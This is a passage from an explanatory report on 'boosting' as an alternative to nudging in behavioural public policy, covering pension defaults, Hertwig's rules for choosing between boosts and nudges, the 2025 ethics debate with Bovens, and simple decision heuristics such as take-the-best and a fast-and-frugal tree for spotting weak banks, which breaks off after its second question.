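# Boosting human decision-making by teaching strategies that fit the limits of the mind

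## What boosting is and how it differs from nudging

Boosting aims to improve people's decisions by building their competence to make them. A boost might teach a rule of thumb, a way of reading medical statistics or a technique for resisting distraction, and people remain free to use the new skill or not. Boosting is part of behavioural public policy, which applies psychology and behavioural economics to government. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) give the standard account of it and compare it with the better-known practice of nudging. A nudge changes the setting of a choice so that more people pick the option its designer thinks best for them, but it leaves their skills as they are.

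Saving for retirement shows the contrast. An employer who wants staff to save more can enrol them all in the pension plan and let anyone who objects opt out. Nobody has to learn anything, and most people end up saving because most do nothing. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the American economic research organisation NBER, includes a comparison in which workers hired before automatic enrolment took about 20 months to reach a participation rate of about 80%. Participation was higher among those hired afterwards.

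The employer could instead teach the rule of 72, which estimates how many years a sum takes to double by dividing 72 by the yearly percentage growth rate. At 6% a year, money doubles in about 12 years, so a contribution at age 30 doubles three times by age 66 and grows about eightfold. By the same rule, an unpaid debt at 18% doubles in about four years. *Boosting*, a review of the field (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), lists this rule among financial boosts. A worker who has learned it may still decide to spend the money now.

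### Ideal standards, descriptions and advice

The rule of 72 is only an approximation, and whether that is a flaw depends on what the rule is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes three kinds of theory about decisions. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a decision, a descriptive theory explains or predicts what people do, and a prescriptive theory recommends what they should do, given what they are capable of. In the entry's example from arithmetic, Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers using succession and induction, set the standard for children and adults alike. But the axioms are useless as a lesson plan, and a good course for children differs from one for adults even though the right answers are the same.

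For decisions the usual ideal standard is expected utility theory. It scores an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Here P is the option, pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the value of that outcome to the person. A bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 scores ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, if each euro has the same value to the person. This calculation is easy, but doing the same for a pension requires probabilities for wages, investment returns and lifespan over several decades, which few people could supply.

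Even where the calculation is possible, it may be a waste of effort. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, gave the example of someone betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage doubted that the theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox, though a later framework, resource rationality, includes that effort in the standard. A prescriptive strategy, then, is a procedure that real people can carry out. The ideal standard can help to judge how well the procedure works, but people do not have to follow the standard itself when they decide.

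### Bounded rationality and its two readings

The case for such procedures goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who in the 1950s criticized the idea of economic man as an all-knowing calculator. He proposed bounded rationality instead, which means deciding well enough with the time, knowledge and computing power people have. The limits come partly from the mind and partly from the size of the problems. A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a game with some 40 turns a side has around 10 to the power of 118 possible sequences. Players therefore search only some of these and stop when they find a move that looks good enough, which Simon called satisficing. He also stressed that a limited method can do very well if it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it.

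Psychologists have since taken this idea in two directions. From the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a research programme now known as heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Kahneman and Tversky granted that such rules usually work, but they focused on the predictable errors the rules produce, judged against logic, probability theory and the axioms of rational choice. One such error is base-rate neglect, as when people interpreting a positive medical test tend to forget how rare the disease is. Kahneman described the aim as mapping bounded rationality by studying the biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from optimal ones.

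Nudging rests on this reading and draws on Kahneman's division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2, which could correct System 1 but often fails to. Experts in business and medicine make some of the same errors as everyone else, so decades of practice do not seem to prevent them. If that is right, designing policies that put the errors to good use seems more worthwhile than training people to avoid them.

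Boosting grew largely out of the simple-heuristics programme that Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues began in the 1990s. Its researchers found that a rule that ignores some of the available information can match or beat a complicated method, particularly when data are scarce and the future is uncertain. A complicated model can fit chance patterns in a small sample and then predict badly. On this view, a heuristic's success depends on its fit with the environment, which is called ecological rationality. The programme's members accept that a rule that works in one environment may fail badly in another. But teaching could repair such a failure by giving people a better rule for the setting or by showing them when to switch.

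Herzog and Hertwig trace part of the disagreement to how psychologists ran their experiments. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s tended to give people repeated trials with feedback, and a 1967 review of them concluded that probability theory was a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. Heuristics-and-biases studies mostly used written scenarios, with little practice or feedback. The psychologist Lawrence Phillips complained in 1983 that the field had become "a psychology of first impressions". Both sets of findings may well be sound, since people can struggle with a word problem the first time they read it and still do much better with experience. It remains unclear how much experience they need and whether it helps with a different problem.

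Most accounts comparing the two readings come from researchers who favour boosting, and this biases how they describe the other side. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) even call nudging's view of people a "deficit" model. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) examined how well each policy matches the theory behind it and found gaps on both sides, with larger ones for nudging. Boosting does not depend on Gigerenzer's programme. Its advocates need only hold that people's ways of thinking and motivating themselves can change and are worth developing.

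### Defining the nudge and the boost

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of the nudge in 2008. They defined it as any feature of the "choice architecture" that shifts people's behavior in a predictable direction without removing any options or changing economic incentives much. Choice architecture is the setting in which people make a decision, such as the order of a list, the wording of a form, or what happens if nobody ticks a box. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

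Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define boosts as interventions that target competences rather than immediate behaviour. The competence may be narrow, such as keeping accounts, or general, such as understanding statistics. A boost can work on the mind, for instance by teaching a decision strategy, or on the environment, by presenting information in a form people can reason with. Its aim must be transparent so that people who share it can accept the boost and others can refuse.

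The two authors compare nudges and boosts on seven dimensions. They use the clearest cases of each: nudges that don't give people information, such as defaults, and boosts that should leave people with a lasting skill. Four of the dimensions are directly relevant to teaching.

| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour, such as joining a pension plan | A competence, such as working out how savings grow |
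| Causal path | A change in the setting works together with inertia and similar tendencies | A person gains a skill, some knowledge or a decision tool, and then applies it |
| Reversibility | Behaviour tends to go back once the nudge ends | The effect should outlast the intervention |
| Transparency | People may not notice the nudge or see how it works | People must know the aim, because they have to cooperate |

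Transparency is less simple than the table suggests, because many defaults are public and employees can know that their firm has enrolled them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019), in *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, reply that people can see a default without seeing how it changes their own behaviour. They also concede that a boost in a compulsory school curriculum would curtail pupils' autonomy. Unlike ordinary schooling, boosts as they describe them mostly teach adults how to do something, in minutes or hours, and often at the moment when the need arises.

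### Save More Tomorrow against a savings boost

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use a pension scheme as their example for a full comparison. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) asked employees to commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into retirement savings. The scheme uses present bias, the strong pull of immediate rewards, because giving up money next year feels less painful than giving it up today. Contributions rise only when pay does, so take-home pay need not fall, which avoids people's special dislike of losses. Inertia then keeps employees in the plan. At the first company to adopt it, 78% of employees offered the plan joined, and 80% of those were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months.

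Those employees had chosen to join. Many employers have since made rising contributions the default, and the gains from doing so look much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added 0.2%. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, and 29% the third. Workers outside the schemes also raised their contributions over time, which closed much of the gap. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the increases was higher, at around 60%, in records from the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assumed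 that higher rate, the estimated effects rose but stayed well below the estimates from earlier methods.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff knew of no established boost with the same goal, so they sketched one. Its first part replaces lessons on compounding, inflation and diversification with simple rules, such as the 1/N rule, which splits the money equally among the N funds on offer. The second part strengthens people's sense of connection with their future selves. In one set of experiments, people who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves became more willing to wait for a later reward. Because the experimenters supplied the images, this would become a boost in the full sense only if people learned to picture their older selves unaided when making a decision. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not predict that their boost would raise saving more than the nudge does, and they see no reason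 why an employer could not offer both.

### Short-term and long-term boosts

The distinction between short-term and long-term boosts recurs throughout the field. A short-term boost is a tool, usually provided by someone else, that improves decisions in one setting. A long-term boost teaches people a skill they can use on their own, later and in other settings.

Herzog and Hertwig illustrate boosting and nudging with a medical problem. At a clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of those with sepsis, 80% show a certain set of symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. How likely is a patient with the symptoms to have sepsis? Most people find this question hard in percentages but much easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one population. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17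 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or about 47%.

A clinic that prints these counts on a leaflet gives its readers a short-term boost. They understand this case but may be as lost as before when the next leaflet uses percentages. A course that teaches people to turn percentages into counts themselves is a long-term boost, because they then depend less on whoever writes the leaflet.

Short-term boosts are similar to what Sunstein calls educative nudges, which inform people through warnings, reminders and labels. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that the two largely overlap. Sunstein has remarked that some of the best nudges are boosts, which is one of several objections to distinguishing boosts from nudges at all.

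### The reversibility criterion

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a practical test for doubtful cases. If an effective intervention is removed and everything else stays the same, it was probably a nudge if behaviour reverts to what it was before, and probably a boost if the behaviour persists. This is because, by definition, a nudge changes only the setting, whereas a boost builds a competence that stays with the person.

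Whether an effect lasts after the intervention is removed is an imperfect test of whether it was a boost. Someone who eats every day in a canteen that has moved the crisps away from eye level may form a habit that lasts after the crisps are moved back. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that the nudge has then turned into a boost. This is a little awkward, since the same canteen could be a nudge for one customer and a boost for another, and nobody could tell which in advance. The test also misses short-term boosts, whose benefit normally ends when the helpful display is removed. People can also keep a skill without using it, if the behaviour does not suit their values. A trial that measures only behaviour would miss this, so it helps to test the skill separately, some time after the training has ended.

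Job changes give a rough idea of what happens to the effect of a pension nudge when workers leave the firm that provided it. A worker who moves from one firm with automatic contribution increases to another starts again at the lowest contribution rate. Choi and colleagues also found that departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their workplace accounts. But employees with similar balances withdrew at similar rates whether or not the firm had nudged them, so this is not a clean test of whether the nudge's effect is reversible. Trials that deliberately remove the intervention and follow people afterwards give better evidence.

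### Self-control, self-nudging and decision strategies

Many boosts teach skills other than calculation. Some teach self-control, for instance by having people plan when and how they will act and what might get in the way, or pair a dull task with a treat, such as an audiobook at the gym. Others teach self-nudging, in which people change their own surroundings using methods a policymaker might use on them. A person might keep chocolate out of sight, or install an app that adds a pause before a distracting website opens. Herzog and Hertwig report that one such app, one sec, reduced how often people opened their chosen apps by 57% after six weeks. The user picks both the target and the obstacle, which removes much of the worry about manipulation.

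Taught decision strategies, the subject of this report, are a narrower class of boost. They specify what information to look for, how to combine it and when to stop looking. Psychologists first studied many of these heuristics to describe what people already do, but Herzog and Hertwig point out that people can also learn them as rules to follow. A self-nudger can set up the kitchen or the phone once and then rely on it, whereas someone who has learned a decision strategy has to recognise when it fits a new problem and carry out the steps again each time.

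## Deciding whether to teach, nudge or regulate

Learning a decision strategy takes time and effort that not everyone can spare, so a government or clinic has to decide whether teaching is the right tool before designing a course. *When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) proposes six rules for choosing between a boost and a nudge, but does not argue that either is better in general.

Hertwig starts by comparing the advantages and drawbacks of each approach. A default such as automatic enrolment saves people the trouble of deciding and costs little to set up, but its designers may know only what suits the average person. An organ donation default, for example, registers people who don't want to donate but never get round to opting out. Boosts usually demand more effort. Some take minutes, while one course that teaches first-year university women to resist sexual assault takes 12 hours.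 Hertwig expects boosts to cause fewer errors, because only people who want the skill will take it up. That may be optimistic, since people can misapply a rule they have only half learned.

### The six rules

| Situation | Better choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People lack the ability or motivation to learn | Nudge | A lesson on test results is no use to someone who can't do basic arithmetic |
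| Their goals are unknown, differ from person to person, or conflict | Boost | A saver may need the money now for a child's education |
| The nudge works only if people don't notice it or see how it works | Boost | Shoppers buy more of what is at eye level without realising it |
| The government may not act in people's interests, or lets firms manipulate them | Boost | A company describes a drug's benefits in large relative numbers and its harms in small absolute ones |
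| The aim is lasting behaviour that carries over to other settings | Boost | A redesigned school canteen doesn't change what pupils buy on the way home |
| One of the two is likely to have bad side effects | The other one | Someone nudged into a salad at lunch may feel free to eat more at dinner |

Hertwig treats the top four rows as requirements, so a policy that fails one of them cannot make up for it with other merits. The bottom two are part of the comparison of costs and benefits. He calls side effects an empirical question for both kinds of policy and has no general evidence that boosts have fewer.

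The rule about ability supports nudging less than it appears to, because people who are too stretched to learn a new skill may also be too stretched to opt out of a default that doesn't suit them. The nudge would then still cost little, but it would lose much of the freedom of choice that was supposed to justify it.

Hertwig argues that the government has no public authority for a nudge that most people would reject once they heard about it. He adopts a version of the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which officials should not pursue policies they could not defend in public. Some ethicists think it is enough that an observant person could spot a hidden nudge, but Hertwig finds this too weak.

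Herzog and Hertwig later turned the rules into a checklist. Boosting requires people who are able and motivated to learn. For nudging they list six questions, covering goals, secrecy, benevolence and lasting effects, and they call a nudge questionable if the answer to any of them is yes. Taken literally, this is too strict, and the questions work better as points to consider than as grounds for rejecting a nudge. One is whether the private sector can create toxic choice settings, and in most markets it obviously can. Manipulative firms are a good reason to teach people how to defend themselves, but a weak reason to reject a well-meant public default.

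In some cases there is no choice because only a nudge or only a boost is known. Hertwig knew of no boost that stops drivers from speeding, but narrower white lines painted on the road slow them down by making them feel they are going faster. No one had proposed a nudge against maths anxiety. In other cases the two can be combined, for instance by rearranging a canteen and teaching pupils a few simple rules for choosing food.

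### A worked case: screening for prostate cancer

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to encourage men to take the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. Hertwig gives realistic figures: about 6.3% of the men have the disease, the test detects about 21% of those cases, and 6% of healthy men also test positive. In natural frequencies, 63 of 1,000 men have prostate cancer, and 13 of them test positive. So do 56 of the 937 men without it. Only 13 of the 69 men with a positive result, or 19%, therefore have cancer. The test also misses 50 of the 63 cancers, so a man with a negative result still has about a 5% chance of having the disease.

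The service could nudge men to attend, for example with a letter that gives survival rates instead of death rates. Most of the rules count against such a nudge. Men's goals differ, and someone who is glad to be screened for bowel cancer may sensibly refuse a test as weak as this one. The letter would work only because readers don't notice that survival and death rates describe the same facts. Doctors may not be neutral advisers either, since those who fear being sued tend to order more tests than their patients need. And a man who learns to turn percentages into counts can use the skill when he is offered a different test.

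It is harder to judge whether men are able and willing to learn. The training takes less than two hours and requires some arithmetic. Men who can't or won't do it could get a leaflet with the counts already worked out, which is a short-term boost. Under these rules, the service should explain the test and let each man decide. The answer could be different for a test that saves many lives and does little harm, because far fewer people would have reason to refuse it.

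### Why a policymaker might withhold a free boost

The rules are of little use if the person applying them would rather not boost. In the game-theoretic model in *Nudge versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019), a policymaker may choose not to cure a person's bias even when the cure is permanent and free.

In each round the person picks one of two actions, written as −1 and 1. Let a be the chosen action, x the action that is best for the person, and y the action the policymaker wants. The payoffs are then:

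person: a · x

policymaker: a · y

Each of them gains a point if the action matches and loses a point if it doesn't. The person has to infer x from the context, such as a medical test result or the layout of a canteen. A bias makes the person misread this clue, and experience never corrects the mistake. The policymaker knows about the bias and can do nothing, nudge by changing the context as the person perceives it, or boost. A boost immediately and permanently removes the bias, so nudges that rely on it stop working.

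If there is only one round and the policymaker wants what is best for the person, no policy does better than boosting. In one of the paper's examples, a man overestimates how good he is at picking a canteen that suits his calorie needs that day. He eats whatever meal the canteen encourages, which is the right choice 60% of the time. A nudge towards light meals raises this to 80%, and so does a boost.

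The result changes when the rounds repeat and the two sides agree in some contexts but not in others. Suppose they agree in six rounds out of ten and disagree in four, and nudges always work. A policymaker who nudges every time always gets the preferred action and scores 10. After a boost, the person follows their own interests, so the policymaker gains six points, loses four and scores 2. More generally, if A is the policymaker's expected gain from rounds of agreement and C the expected gain from getting their way in rounds of conflict, nudging yields A + C and boosting yields A − C. Nudging therefore scores higher however rare the conflicts are, because it produces the same actions as a boost when the two sides agree and the policymaker's preferred action when they don't.

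Withholding the boost can even hurt both sides in the short run. Suppose now that they agree in only four rounds out of ten, and that nudges don't work in those rounds. Without a boost, both lose a point in each of the four rounds because of the person's bias, but the policymaker gains six points by nudging in the others, for a total of 2. With a boost, the policymaker's total is −2. A patient policymaker will therefore refuse to boost even when it would immediately benefit both sides. An impatient one may boost, because the loss of control comes later. Hertwig and Ryall point out the odd implication that short-sighted politicians may be more willing to educate voters, since their successors will be the ones who lose control.

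Even an unselfish policymaker may want a different outcome from the person making the choice. In another of the paper's examples, an elderly man has symptoms that indicate colitis in 95% of cases and colon cancer in 5%, and a test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time. He wants conventional treatment if he has cancer and natural remedies if he has colitis. The policymaker prefers the opposite, because drugs for colitis often work, while cancer treatment at his age is expensive and barely prolongs life. Left alone, the man trusts the test and chooses the treatment he wants for his disease 90% of the time. A boost would raise this to 95% by teaching him that colitis is more likely whatever the test indicates, while a nudge from the policymaker would lower it to 10%.

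Elections give policymakers only a limited incentive to boost. Hertwig and Ryall also modelled a policymaker who serves for three rounds and earns a bonus, such as re-election, if the person's total score is not negative at the end. This policymaker always nudges in the first round, and later boosts only if bad results have put a large enough bonus in doubt. A person who does well by luck despite the nudges never gets the boost. Good intentions are not enough either, because a policymaker who shares the public's bias would see nothing to correct.

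The model treats boosts as free, which strengthens the result, because real ones cost money and would be even less attractive to such a policymaker. But it also weakens the result by assuming that people never learn from their mistakes and that nobody else can teach them, although in reality schools, charities and journalists might. Hertwig himself wrote that it was unclear how far the result applies to real policymakers, and the paper has no data on them. Still, the result is a reason not to leave the decision about teaching solely to the agency that does the nudging.

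### Is the distinction worth making?

All of this assumes that boosts and nudges differ. Sunstein's remark that some of the best nudges are boosts suggests that boosting is just a good kind of nudging. Hertwig replies that educative nudges, such as warning labels, only give people accurate information, and people who know what they should do often fail to do it. A boost is supposed to teach them how to act on what they know.

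The reply works well for training courses but less well for simple information. Herzog and Hertwig count learning the less familiar symptoms of a heart attack as a boost, because that knowledge alone can save a life. But if a warning label is a nudge, it is hard to see why a poster listing those symptoms would be a boost.

Sims and Müller (2018) raise a different objection in *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference*. According to a summary in Mapping Ignorance's *Is boost the new nudge?*, they conclude that ethical questions about a policy need answers case by case, so calling a policy a boost does not settle whether it is acceptable. Anyone who thinks boosts are ethically better would have to defend a particular theory of autonomy or evaluate the heuristics that the policies rely on. The social setting may matter more than the type of policy.

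*Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2018) comes closest to a reply, although it was not written as one. Grüne-Yanoff argues that boosts and nudges should both respect people's own considered view of what is good for them, but that they have to meet different requirements to do so because they change behaviour in different ways. This could mean, for example, that the designer of a pension default has to know roughly how much people want to save, while someone who teaches the rule of 72 does not.

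The two positions are compatible. A critic who knows that a policy is a nudge has reason to ask whether its designer understands people's goals and whether people could easily opt out. The answers depend on the policy, and a well-known default that people can leave with one click could be more respectful than a compulsory course.

### The 2025 exchange

The dispute sharpened in 2025, when the journal *Behavioural Public Policy* published an attack on nudging, a criticism of boosting and a reply. Hertwig and colleagues opened the exchange by arguing that nudging treats people as incapable and that this view does harm. One of their main examples is the British response to COVID-19. In March 2020, officials feared that the public would soon tire of restrictions, and the government waited until 23 March to order people to stay at home. Most people kept to the rules, and later research linked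 this to a sense of shared identity. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that policy should build people's capacity to act together.

The example shows that officials underestimated the public, but it is weaker evidence about nudges, because a stay-at-home order is not a nudge. It also does not show that boosts would have done better.

In his response, *The ethics of boost*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) finds the idea of building people's capacities attractive but doubts that boosts are morally superior to nudges. His hardest case is breast screening. He describes a diagram that shows what happens to 200 women with and without screening. Four die of breast cancer if they are not screened, and three if they are. But screening leads three women to undergo treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the diagram, although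 its leaflet gives these main figures in words. Across the country, screening saves about 1,300 lives each year and leads to unnecessary treatment for about 4,000 women.

Bovens suspects the NHS worried that the diagram would put women off. If so, clearer information could improve women's understanding and still lead to more deaths. He suggests that a health service might then "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

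Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, object that the diagram leaves out false positives, which can cause anxiety and harm healthy women. They want women to have more information, and they trust neither the medical industry nor well-meaning nudgers to weigh the benefits and harms for people whose preferences differ. But the conflict Bovens describes would remain, because adding the false positives would make screening look worse and might reduce attendance further. The two sides disagree about whether a health service should put informed choice or the number of lives saved first when it can't have both. It is unclear how often that happens, and Bovens has no evidence that the diagram would have kept women away.

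Bovens also argues from self-nudging, which Hertwig and colleagues count as a boost. He reasons that if people can build their capacities by nudging themselves, they can also do it by letting someone else nudge them. A man might ask his wife to plan meals that help him eat better, or choose an employer whose canteen encourages him to do so. Voters could likewise let an elected government nudge them, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

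The reply does not address this argument, but the cases differ because the man can withdraw his permission whenever he likes, while a citizen who voted against the government never gave any. Bovens's two safeguards are meant to protect such citizens, so his argument depends on how well the safeguards work in practice, which is again a question about particular nudges.

Bovens also shows how the same policy can boost one person and nudge another. Hertwig and colleagues recommend longer family meals, because a trial found that children ate more fruit and vegetables when meals lasted about ten minutes longer. Bovens writes that the parents may have gained a skill, but the children have not, since their parents are nudging them. He adds that the children in the trial drank more sugary drinks too, so he isn't sure that the longer meals were healthier.

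In his view, academics invent labels like "nudge" and "boost" to market their ideas, and the labels don't help much in judging a policy. Hertwig and colleagues accept that labels can oversimplify, but defend them as a way to tell policymakers what an approach assumes about people and which values it serves.

### Blame and the case for regulation

Teaching people to cope with a harmful product can make the harm look like their own fault. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein have made this objection more broadly, to policies aimed at individuals, and Herzog and Hertwig discuss it, as does Bovens. Chater and Loewenstein distinguish the "i-frame", in which policy tries to change individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", in which it changes the system of rules and incentives. They argue that industries promote the i-frame to avoid regulation. The fossil fuel lobby, for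 instance, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and credit card companies pushed for lessons in financial literacy.

According to Chater and Loewenstein, measures aimed at individuals also crowd out reform, because politicians and business leaders prefer to hand responsibility to the public. Bovens applies this argument to boosts. An app that helps parents do maths with their children may be useful, he writes, but the greater need may be fairer funding for schools. Hertwig and colleagues themselves say that nudging can let governments avoid responsibility, so they can hardly dismiss the same objection to boosts.

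Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge the risk but answer that people need some protection in the meantime. Regulation is often slow, partly because companies lobby against it, and online services change faster than the law. Public nudges also cannot reach some settings. Ultra-processed food accounts for more than half of the calories in the average American diet, and people eat most of it at home or in shops and restaurants. In their reply to Bovens, Hertwig and colleagues add that they do not object to seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes, and that new laws come about because people fight for them.

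So boosts and laws are compatible in principle, but the crowding-out objection is that, in practice, a government can point to a new course as proof that it has acted. To answer the objection, researchers would have to find out whether support for a law falls once such a course exists.

Hertwig's six rules compare only nudges and boosts, so they don't cover when to ban or tax something. But some situations call for more than teaching. Hertwig and colleagues note that people who understand why fresh air reduces the spread of a virus cannot use that knowledge in a building whose windows don't open. The owner has to change the building, and regulation may be the only way to make that happen. Harm to other people is another common reason for laws, since teaching a skill doesn't protect anyone if the person causing the harm doesn't want to learn it. *Nudge, Boost, or Design?*, by Reijula, Kuorikoski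 and colleagues, adds cases in which people's choices affect one another. Both nudges and boosts have limits in these cases, and the rules under which people interact may need to change.

### Who benefits from teaching

Boosts may also give the most help to people who need it least. People with more education, time and confidence find it easier to learn a new skill, so a voluntary course could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Herzog and Hertwig call this a serious risk and say its size depends on the boost. Almost any driver can learn to open the car door with the far hand, which makes them turn and look for cyclists, but using a decision tree takes more concentration.

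They also point out that nudges can affect people unequally. Opting out takes some knowledge and effort, so less educated or poorer people may be more likely to stay with a default. These groups gain the most from a default that suits them, but are the least likely to opt out of one that doesn't.

Some boosts seem to reduce inequality. Herzog and Hertwig cite a short school programme that taught children to plan for their goals and for likely obstacles, and that narrowed the later gap in higher-education enrolment between richer and poorer pupils. In a study of the maths app, children whose parents were anxious about maths finished the school year almost three months ahead of similar children who had not used it. Both programmes reached young children, and the school programme did not require pupils to sign up. A course that adults have to seek out could widen inequality, and researchers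 would miss this if they measured only the average improvement among people who took it. They would also need to compare people with different levels of education and count those who never enrolled.

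## Finding a simple rule that suits the task

To find a rule that a government or clinic can teach, researchers study the task. They list the cues (the pieces of information a person could look up), check how well each one predicts the outcome, and choose a way of combining them. Three kinds of rule are simple enough to use without a computer. A one-reason rule relies on the best cue that separates the options, a fast-and-frugal tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, and tallying counts the cues, giving each equal weight.

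### Checking the cues

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, measure how good a cue is by its validity:

validity = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue

Suppose the task is to say which of two cities has more people, and one cue is whether a city has a football club in the top league. The cue is usable only when just one of the cities has such a club. If there are 100 such pairs and the city with the club is larger in 80 of them, the cue's validity is 0.8. A cue with high validity can still be of little use. A country's capital is often its largest city, but knowing this helps only with pairs that include the capital.

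Researchers also need a cut-off to sort single cases into two groups. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) looked for measures in banks' 2006 figures that could have predicted which banks would fail in the financial crisis. For each measure, they found the cut-off with the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of failing banks it flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of surviving banks it flags). The leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, had a gap of 39 percentage points. A more elaborate ratio that gives less weight to safer assets had a gap of about 22 points.

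### Three kinds of rule

The best-known one-reason rule for choosing between two options is take-the-best. The person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that favours one option, and picks that option. This suits tasks in which each cue outweighs all the lower-ranked ones together. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can't overturn the first, so adding up the weights would give the same answer. Take-the-best also does well when the cues overlap so much that a second one adds little information. People who don't know which cues are best can use a more cautious version and stop once two cues favour the same option.

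A fast-and-frugal tree classifies one case at a time by asking a series of questions, any of which can settle the classification. Aikman and colleagues describe one for patients who may have serious heart disease. The doctor first looks at the electrocardiogram, and if a part of the trace called the ST segment is raised, the patient goes to intensive care. If it isn't, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom. If it isn't, the patient goes to a normal ward. If it is, the doctor checks a short list of other symptoms, and any one of them sends the patient to intensive care. Trees suit urgent decisions and cases with missing information, because the person can often decide before needing the remaining information.

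The questions don't have to be in order of validity. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of rival red deer stags, which roar at each other first, then walk side by side, and fight only if neither has backed down. Fighting is the most informative test, but it comes last because it requires close contact, whereas a roar carries through the forest. A doctor might similarly start with whichever test result is available first.

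Tallying doesn't rank or weight the cues, so it suits tasks with several cues of similar quality. Early studies found that it did well when the cues together explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there were ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues were correlated. With eight cues, the limit would be 80 cases, and many clinics or small firms would have no more than that.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 tasks, such as judging which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best and tallying both predicted better on average than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for each cue. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two. Regression did better only on the half of the data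 used for fitting. But ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook, so someone had already picked out sensible cues. A person with a new problem would have to find such cues first.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain why complicated methods can predict badly from small samples by dividing a method's prediction error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

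Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have had. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict.

Suppose a clinic has three weeks of records and wants to predict how many patients will come in week 4. The underlying numbers for the four weeks are 22, 24, 26 and 28, but chance shifts the recorded numbers slightly. The clinic is equally likely to have either of the two samples below. It could draw a quadratic curve exactly through the three points and extend it to week 4, or it could use the average of the three weeks as its prediction.

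| Records | Prediction from the curve | Prediction from the average | Underlying number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 22, 27 | 38 | 24 | 28 |
| 21, 26, 25 | 18 | 24 | 28 |

The curve fits the past perfectly but is wrong by 10 patients each time. Its two predictions have a mean of 28, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100. The average misses the upward trend, so it has a bias of 4 patients, or 16 when squared, but no variance. Leaving noise aside, the cruder rule therefore has the smaller squared error, 16 against 100. A straight line would beat both, because it gives 28 from either sample, but the clinic doesn't know that the trend is straight. With years of records, the curve would come close to the truth, while the average would fall further behind.

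The 1/N rule, which splits savings equally, estimates nothing from past data, so it has no variance. In a test on seven investment problems, it ranked first among 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another. Aikman and colleagues cite an estimate that, with 25 assets, the complicated methods would need more than 250 years of data to do better.

Simple rules do not always predict better. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2025) conclude that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. Very complex models have succeeded at protein folding and climate forecasting, and some models with more parameters than data points have benefits that one would not expect from the simple version of the bias-variance argument. Theory can also be a poor guide to which simple rule will predict best. Gigerenzer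 and Brighton found that, in one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted worse than a more complicated version of itself. The safest course is to test a rule on new cases before teaching it. Where a computer model predicts better, a simple rule may still be useful to people who have to decide without one.

### A tree for spotting weak banks

Aikman and colleagues, several of whom had worked at the Bank of England, had data on 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. They counted many banks that governments had rescued as failures. Their tree has four questions, and a red flag means that the bank looks vulnerable:

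1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, the bank gets a red flag. If not, go on.
2. Is the bank's stock market value below 16.8% of its assets, with safer assets given less weight? If so, it gets a red flag. If not, go on.
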